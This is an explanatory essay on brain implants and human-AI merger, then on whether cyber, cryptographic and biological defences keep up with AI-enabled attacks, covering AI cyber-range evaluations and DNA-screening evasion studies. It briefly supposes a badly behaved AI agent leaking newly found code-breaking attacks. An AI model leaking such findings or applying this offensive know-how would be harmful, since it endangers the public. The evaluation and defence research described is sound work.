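Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He could no longer speak intelligibly. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used in speech. The system works like this:

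1. The man tries to say a sentence. Neurons near the electrodes fire, and the equipment measures the resulting voltages 30,000 times a second.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer calculates two numbers for each electrode: how many times the voltage spiked, which indicates neurons firing, and how strong the signal was.
3. A neural network trained on his earlier attempts turns these 512 numbers into probabilities for each of the 39 sounds of American English.
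4. Language models find the likeliest words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can speak them in a copy of his old voice.

Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with six to seven using a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

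The system got more than 99 per cent of words right when he repeated sentences from a screen, but his own conversation was harder to decode. It got 53 per cent of his conversational sentences exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and he rated 26 per cent "mostly correct".

The implant decodes attempts to move muscles, which are much easier to identify than thoughts. Researchers could train the network because they knew which sentence the man was trying to say. Nobody has comparable labels for abstract ideas, which probably involve neurons across much of the cortex. Extending someone's thinking would require solving this problem as well as adding more electrodes.

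### Cortex, surface and blood vessels

Implants differ mainly in how close the electrodes get to the neurons:

| Position | What the electrodes detect | Longest follow-up in a person | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex | Individual neurons firing | 10 years | Surgery through the skull, damage to brain tissue |
| On its surface | Combined activity of many neurons | 7.5 years | Surgery through the skull, less detail |
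| In a blood vessel | Combined activity, through the vessel wall | More than 5 years | Risk of clots, little detail, few possible positions |

Surface electrodes may give steadier signals because losing a few neurons hardly changes the combined activity of a large group, as *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains. The best-known device placed inside a blood vessel is Synchron's Stentrode. According to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for doctors, it has 16 electrodes on a mesh tube that sits in a large vein beside the motor cortex. Surgeons insert it through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull.

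Few people have these devices. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has since implanted its 1,024-electrode device in more than 30 people.

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink users have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company aims for 140, about the speed of conversation. Mass General Brigham reports a top speed of 22 words a minute in a separate trial, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

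These results are hard to compare. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jones, 2026) shows that a system can look more useful than it is if researchers test it only on words in its vocabulary.

Progress also depends on ordinary engineering. On 12 November 2026 Synchron stopped enrolling patients in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the wire between the electrodes and the electronics. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that the company had found no danger to patients, and that ten people had received the first-generation device.

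### How long implants last and what goes wrong

The largest safety record that Xing and colleagues describe comes from BrainGate, a long-running research programme that implants electrodes in the cortex. Its first 14 participants had their implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. Investigators attributed 68 medical problems to the devices, six of them serious. That is about two problems per person per year, and one serious problem per person every five and a half years. About half of the 68 were skin problems, mostly where the connector passed through the scalp. According to *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, the programme recorded no deaths or permanent disabilities from the devices.

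Electrodes can stop working without harming anyone. Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, reports that 85 per cent of the electrodes in Neuralink's first patient failed after threads slipped out of his brain, though he regained good control once the company changed its software. In the man with ALS, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of his four arrays were still detecting activity after 19 months.

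Xing and colleagues also describe a woman in the Netherlands who used a surface implant at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Eventually she could no longer control it reliably, although engineers found no technical fault. If someone did part of their thinking on an implant, a similar failure could take away some of their ability to think.

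### Writing to the brain

Merging with machines requires information to travel into the brain as well as out of it. The most successful device for sending information in is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the nerve from the ear and has given hearing to about a million people. The implant uses a pathway that already carries sound to the brain, so the brain can learn to interpret the signals.

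Stimulating the cortex directly has produced simpler results. Xing and colleagues describe five people with electrodes in the area that handles touch, who felt sensations when researchers sent pulses of current. The participants received more than 170 million pulses over a combined 27 years, and one could still feel the stimulation after ten years. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation ended, usually for less than ten seconds, but it was never painful. But the current needed to produce a sensation rose over the years, and these short, supervised sessions can't show whether constant stimulation would be safe.

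Researchers have also tried to improve memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, which helps form memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They used patterns based on each patient's own brain activity, and scores on memory tests rose by about a third. This suggests that implants might improve thinking, but the stimulation only strengthened memories the patients were already forming.

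Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling devices and producing speech, which both involve reading signals from the brain. It lists a trial for restoring sight, which requires writing signals to the brain, as "upcoming", though the company has put a visual implant in a blind cat.

Neuralink has also patented a different kind of interface, which uses living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons, grown outside the body, that would lie on the cortex and extend connections into it. A camera or electrodes could read their activity, and light could make them fire. Living connections might avoid the damage that wires do, but a patent doesn't show that the method works.

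### Counting channels

The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. If Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes each recorded one neuron, the shortfall would be:

16 × 10^9 / 1,024 = 1.56 × 10^7, or about 2^24

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Human implants have improved at a similar rate, from 96 electrodes in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024, or one doubling every 5.9 years. Matching every neuron with a channel would take about 24 doublings.

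A merger might not need a channel for every neuron. Kurzweil has described the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers with roughly 100 neurons each, and one channel for each of those might be enough. The table shows how much this would help:

| Channels | Number needed | Doublings from 1,024 | Date, doubling every 7 years | Doubling time needed to arrive by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
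| One per neuron | 16 billion | 24 | about 2190 | 9 months |
| One per 100 neurons | 160 million | 17 | about 2150 | 13 months |
| One per 10,000 neurons | 1.6 million | 11 | about 2100 | 21 months |

Even with one channel per 10,000 neurons, the old trend misses Kurzweil's date by more than half a century.

The trend could speed up. In 2025 Neuralink said it was aiming for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, up from 1,024 in early 2024. That would mean doubling about every 13 months, fast enough to reach one channel per 100 neurons by 2045. But this is a company's target, and the pace would have to continue for nearly two decades after 2028. More channels also need more power, which produces heat, and an implant can't safely warm the surrounding brain by more than a degree or two.

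In 2021 Jeffrey Demas and colleagues recorded about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex using a microscope rather than wires. They had to replace part of the mouse's skull with glass and use neurons genetically altered to glow when active. The method works much less well in a human brain, where most of the cortex is too deep for the microscope to image.

### Medical nanobots

Kurzweil expects nanobots, rather than wires, to connect brains to computers. They would have to fit through capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide, and communicate with both neurons and computers. No such machine exists, but researchers have built devices with some of the necessary abilities.

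In 2025 a team led by Deblina Sarkar at MIT attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried them to an inflamed area of the brain, where the devices turned infrared light from outside the skull into electricity and stimulated nearby neurons. This comes close to Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain without surgery. But the devices contained no computer, couldn't send back data on the neurons' activity, and went only where there was inflammation.

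The same year, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan built swimming robots with a sensor, a simple computer and solar cells. Each is about 0.3 millimetres long, nearly 40 times the width of a red blood cell. If the robots shrank 5.6-fold or fourfold per decade, the rates Kurzweil assumed, they would reach the size of a blood cell in about 2046 or 2051, well after the 2030s. They would still need a radio, a way to communicate with neurons and a power source that works inside the skull.

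### Why healthy people might not want one

A person with paralysis may accept brain surgery to be able to talk. Healthy people already talk much faster than 56 words a minute, so today's implants would give them almost nothing, yet the surgery would carry the same risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the chance of infection from electrodes under the skull's protective lining at 1 to 3 per cent, and the chance of bleeding that causes symptoms at up to 4 per cent.

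Neuralink eventually wants to offer implants to healthy people. Musk believes humans and machines will merge, as Vance reports in *The Merge*. Contrary Research says the company plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown they are consistently safe.

Regulators will probably be slow to approve brain implants. In November 2026, 22 years after the first BrainGate implant, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Permission to run the trial isn't approval of the implant, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The trial is for people with ALS. Regulators weigh risks against medical benefits, so a company would find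 it much harder to justify an implant for someone who isn't ill.

A faster connection between brain and computer might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits of information per second, but that people type, talk and solve puzzles at only about ten bits per second. If thought is that slow, an implant for giving a computer instructions would have little advantage over a microphone. Kurzweil could reply that he wants to add new thinking capacity, so the speed of the old brain needn't limit the combined mind. But then the biological brain couldn't follow most of the new part's thinking.

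### Whether AI would leave the human part behind

Many forecasters expect superintelligence within about a decade, but the trend in recording neurons suggests that people won't merge with machines until the next century. AI might narrow this gap by speeding up brain research. If it produced a century of progress in a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests it could, the number of channels in an implant would double about 14 times, reaching about one for every 800 neurons.

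Designing an implant faster doesn't show how safe it will be after years in a human brain. Michigan Medicine, for example, plans to monitor the first recipient of Paradromics' wireless device for six years. Even if AI made such waits unnecessary, people would have to trust it to design their brain implants before merging with it, so they couldn't rely on the merger to make AI safe.

The biological part may also have little to contribute by then. In the mid-2000s, teams of people and chess programs could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that human advice rarely helps. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better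 than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

The experiments used older AI, and participants used ordinary screens. A direct connection to the brain might help someone tell when to trust the machine and when to overrule it. But it wouldn't make their judgement better than the machine's, and without better judgement they would have no good reason to overrule it.

### Merger without an implant

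On a looser definition, people have been merging with machines for years. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a phone or an AI assistant could be part of its user's mind.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the economy, but the system he worked in was in that respect more intelligent than he was.

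They expect AI to continue this pattern through "centaurs", combinations of people and AI such as one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or large mixed groups. In this sense, they write, the intelligence explosion "is already here". They think policies designed to prevent a single godlike machine may target something that will never exist, and they want more effort to go into institutions in which people and AI systems check one another.

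The history is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence has to be one enormous mind, but a weaker reason to expect people to remain important. Bureaucracies needed scribes because nothing else could do the work, whereas Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the new system to be artificial. They also report that reasoning models do better on hard problems by simulating a debate between several points of view. If a model can do this alone, people may be needed less.

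If "merger" means only using AI, most of what Kurzweil promised is missing. He predicted that people would have thoughts no biological brain can form, but someone who asks an AI assistant a question still has to understand the answer with a biological brain. Unlike an extension of someone's own mind, an assistant can work for anyone, and an employer who has one may no longer need the person who used to work with it. The company that runs the assistant can also change it or switch it off, even if people depend on it.

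## Whether defences keep pace with misuse

If people can't rely on merging with AI to keep them safe, they need ordinary defences, such as software updates, stronger encryption and vaccines. Those who want to press on with AI mostly expect these defences to keep up with attacks, while those who want to hold back mostly doubt it. The evidence up to December 2026 supports different answers for different technologies.

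### What decides the balance

The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack something compared with how hard it is to protect it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain when countries go to war, but it applies just as well to hacking.

It depends partly on what each attack costs. If p is the chance of success, G is what success is worth and c is the cost of trying, an attack pays when:

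p × G > c

Suppose breaking into a company's network is worth $10,000 to a criminal. If each attempt costs $1,000, more than one in ten must succeed for the criminal to profit. If AI cuts the cost to $100, that threshold falls to one in a hundred, so the criminal can make money from targets that used to be too well defended or too small to be worth attacking.

The speed of repair matters too. A software fix protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. The table gives the share of machines still exposed when a working attack appears, if half of the remaining machines install the fix every ten days or every two days:

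| Attack appears after | Half install every 10 days | Half install every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% | almost none |
| 10 days | 50% | 3% |
| 3 days | 81% | 35% |
| 1 day | 93% | 71% |

If AI cuts the time needed to write an attack from a month to three days, the slower group goes from mostly safe to mostly exposed.

The balance between attack and defence also depends on whether an attacker needs one success or many. A burglar needs only one open window, so the owner has to lock them all. But an intruder in a company network usually has to complete a long chain of steps, and the defenders only have to stop one. If an AI succeeds at each of 20 steps 80 per cent of the time, it completes the chain about once in 87 attempts. At 95 per cent per step it completes the chain more than a third of the time, and at 99 per cent more than four times out of five. A fairly modest improvement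 at each step can therefore take a model from almost never completing the chain to usually completing it.

Better tools for both sides don't necessarily cancel out. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that extra effort by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share f of them independently. If defenders repair everything they find, the attackers are left with:

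100 × f × (1 − f)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. On average, attackers find 9 flaws that defenders miss if each side finds 10 per cent of the total, 25 if each finds half, 9 if each finds 90 per cent, and about one if each finds 99 per cent. On this model, AI that is very good at finding flaws would eventually make software safer, but only after a dangerous period. The model assumes that defenders have tools as good as the attackers' and repair the flaws they find immediately.

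### A head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to give defenders better tools than attackers have. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that about 50 organisations got access instead, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. They were to use it to repair important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

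Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

A week later Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders' exclusive access to this class of model had lasted about two months. Competition also limits how long such a head start lasts. In its 2025 cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models anyone can download lagged the best models by six to ten months. It has since measured smaller gaps, though on models that came before Mythos.

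Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw from that of writing an *exploit*, a way for an attacker to use the flaw.

Mythos was a real leap in exploit capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found it seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

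The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so partners may have been searching harder. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the main gain may be that Mythos raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, saving human experts a lot of time.

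### The Zero Energy test

AISI's tests show how quickly the ability to attack has grown. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April Mythos became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

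AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. In earlier ranges it had deliberately left a way in for models to find. This time it left none, followed many standard defensive practices, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
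|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off, so the results don't reflect how they behave in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. Nobody was watching the network, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The network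 was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. But the models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

The test therefore shows that these models can attack a fairly secure network once they have a foothold, but not that they could do the same to a company with an alert security team. AISI considers the results a lower limit on what the models can do.

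Other tests suggest that strong defences still work. The security company Irregular set models to attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the highest tier. In an Anthropic test, an AI attacker took over one deliberately exposed machine and stole credentials from it, but couldn't reach the rest of the network, which was divided into closely guarded segments (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test*). This account comes from Zero Networks, which sells this kind of protection, so it deserves some caution. But the result makes sense, because dividing a network adds steps to an attack.

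### Attacks and repairs outside the laboratory

For most of 2026, defenders seemed to be keeping up. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that they had only a "limited window" to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). The pace of repair kept rising, and by early November large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, while developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026).

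Later that month the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software built for security testing with cheap models that anyone can download. They exploited no new weaknesses, and AI had mainly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

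The best models aren't yet the main danger to most organisations, because attackers have little reason to pay for them when an old, unfixed flaw is enough. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A criminal doesn't mind if an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital can't let an agent change its systems without checking that they will still work. Finding flaws faster doesn't help organisations much unless they can also install the fixes faster.

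### Proving that software is safe

Defenders could also try to remove whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Ordinary testing checks a program's results on some inputs. *Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that the program has some property for every input the proof covers. If the proof shows that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, no attacker can find a covered input that makes it do so, however capable their AI is.

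Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which other programs build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes found bugs and fixed them before writing the proof.

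The proofs have limits. One proof, for a library that deals with RISC-V chips, shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error, but it covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. A proof also can't protect against a weakness that nobody thought to rule out, such as an employee who gives away a password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny fraction of the software in use.

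Still, this is the most promising result for defenders. An attacker normally needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed, but if a proof rules out every flaw of a certain kind, even an attacker with better AI has to look for another kind.

### A discovery that serves attack and defence

Cryptographic codes are harder to repair than software. Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover large primes from their product. If someone finds one, there may be no small error to correct, and everyone who uses a code based on this problem will have to replace it.

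On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer codes that the US government chose for their resistance to future quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

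Knowing how to break a code would help an attacker, but it also gives defenders a reason to stop using that code. Which use comes first depends on who learns of the weakness and how quickly they act. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their research before telling the public, and moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) also describes that statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming.

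Even a fast switch can't protect everything. Someone can record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to break the code is available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with three lengths of time. If x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch takes, and z is how long until attackers can break the old code, some data will become readable too soon if:

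x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, and attackers will be able to break their encryption eight years from now. If switching to new encryption takes three years, the last records sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 13, five years after attackers can break it. Switching in six months would put far fewer records at risk, but it wouldn't protect those that someone has already copied.

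In July, AI had helped codebreakers in a more clearly defensive way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither result affected any system in use. The HAWK finding helped defenders because it came before anyone relied on the method.

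The cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to new ones and AI can help test them first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this holds only if AI doesn't break all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

### The dispute over pausing

In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used codes. They did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for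 new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) leads with the restricted access and the faster switch to new security.

There is a reasonable case for pausing, because finding attacks faster than the world can respond doesn't make it safer. Most organisations would need years to replace their codes, and in that time a spy, a careless employee or a badly behaved AI agent could leak any new attack that a company discovers.

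Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, opposes slowing research into weaknesses in codes. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure instead, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and keep quiet about them. People also trust codes because they have survived attempts to break them, so a pause would leave people relying on less-tested codes.

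Her argument is strong if rivals are close behind. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too, though both have models ahead of nearly everyone else's. If the nearest rival were two years behind, a short pause would do defenders little harm and give them time to switch codes. Both sides want to keep the methods secret for now and replace the old codes quickly, which narrows the disagreement.

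Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing which of their systems to replace first and from checking the findings. Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), says a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The government that learned first also has mixed interests, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

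### What AI can design in biology

AI has produced impressive and mostly beneficial results in biology so far. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised AI. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and about 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Proteins that attach to a chosen target can block a disease, so they are often the starting point for a drug.

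*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), by Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, describes using AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus of the same type, which could be very useful for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team kept viruses that infect people and other animals out of the model's training data, but other developers might not take that precaution.

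Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order is dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. They told the companies and governments before publishing, and the software's makers improved it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

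This fix resembles a software repair, and it worked because the weakness was in software. But it took months, some companies don't screen their orders at all, and in biology a single failure could be enough to cause serious harm.

### How much AI helps non-experts

Somebody has to turn a design on a computer into an actual disease, and people have long debated whether AI could help someone with no training do so. Two careful studies published in 2026 came to different answers because they measured different things.

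*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

To test whether AI helps people do practical work, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks related to handling viruses, using harmless materials. It chose at random who could use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. These percentages represent four people and five people, so the result shows no benefit from AI but can't rule one out. People with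 AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Across the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from about 0.74 to 2.6.

Laboratory work seems to depend on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or repeating a delicate step without contaminating anything. This is a barrier to misuse that hacking lacks, because an AI that can write an attack can usually carry it out too.

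The Active Site result now deserves limited weight because participants used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's. Models that can analyse a video of someone's work and point out mistakes might teach practical skills much better. The study also tested novices, and someone with a few years of training might be able to use advice that a novice can't.

### The wager between Rees and Pinker

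The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that biological terror or error would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people exaggerate such dangers, bet against the prediction through Long Bets, a site where the winnings go to charity.

The deadline passed without any event that everyone agrees met the terms of the bet. But COVID-19 had begun to spread by then, and it killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, so the outcome depends on where the virus came from. Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, since that would count as an error, and Pinker won if it passed naturally from animals to people.

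The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group judged that the evidence favoured a natural origin, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data needed to investigate one. The US Central Intelligence Agency considers a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. Pinker has the better claim so far, because Rees needs proof of an accident and nobody has produced it.

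Even a clear win for Pinker would be weak evidence of how large the danger is. If the chance of such a disaster were an alarming 5 per cent every year, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of none in the 18 years from 2003 to 2020. The dispute also shows how hard it can be to trace a biological disaster. Defenders who can't tell whether an outbreak was natural, an accident or an attack will find it hard to deter anyone or learn what to fix.

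### Why one answer doesn't fit every technology

| | Software | Codes | Diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does for an attacker | Finds flaws and carries out the attack | May find a way to break the code | Gives advice and designs, but not practical skill |
| How long a repair takes | Days, if people install it | Months or years | Months to develop a vaccine, then longer to deliver it |
| What a repair can't undo | Theft and disruption | The loss of secrets that someone has recorded | Illness and death |

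Nobody can send out a vaccine the way a company sends out a software fix, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and a dose for each person. Software fixes don't reach every system either. Many factories and hospitals run old software that nobody updates, and an attack on a hospital can kill people.

Speed is especially important against a threat that spreads. COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approval in a Western country, a record. If an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every five days, it causes about a thousand new cases after 50 days and about a million after 100. Having a vaccine in 50 days instead of 100 would therefore help greatly, but even 50 days is far longer than it takes to send out a software update. Clean indoor air and good masks can help before a vaccine is ready because they work even against diseases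 that nobody has identified yet.

For software, these differences are a reason to give defenders powerful AI early and widely, since they can use it to find flaws, repair them and prove that the repaired code is safe. Holding it back for long would mostly protect attackers who already have cheaper models. For encryption, a period of secrecy makes sense mainly if people use it to switch to new codes.

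The case for holding back is strongest in biology, at least for the few abilities that would help someone cause an epidemic. If a company delays such an ability, governments have time to require DNA makers to screen orders, and hospitals have time to prepare. This narrow form of relinquishment need not stop the protein design that leads to new medicines. But it works only while the companies with the most capable models agree to it and the models that anyone can download remain well behind.
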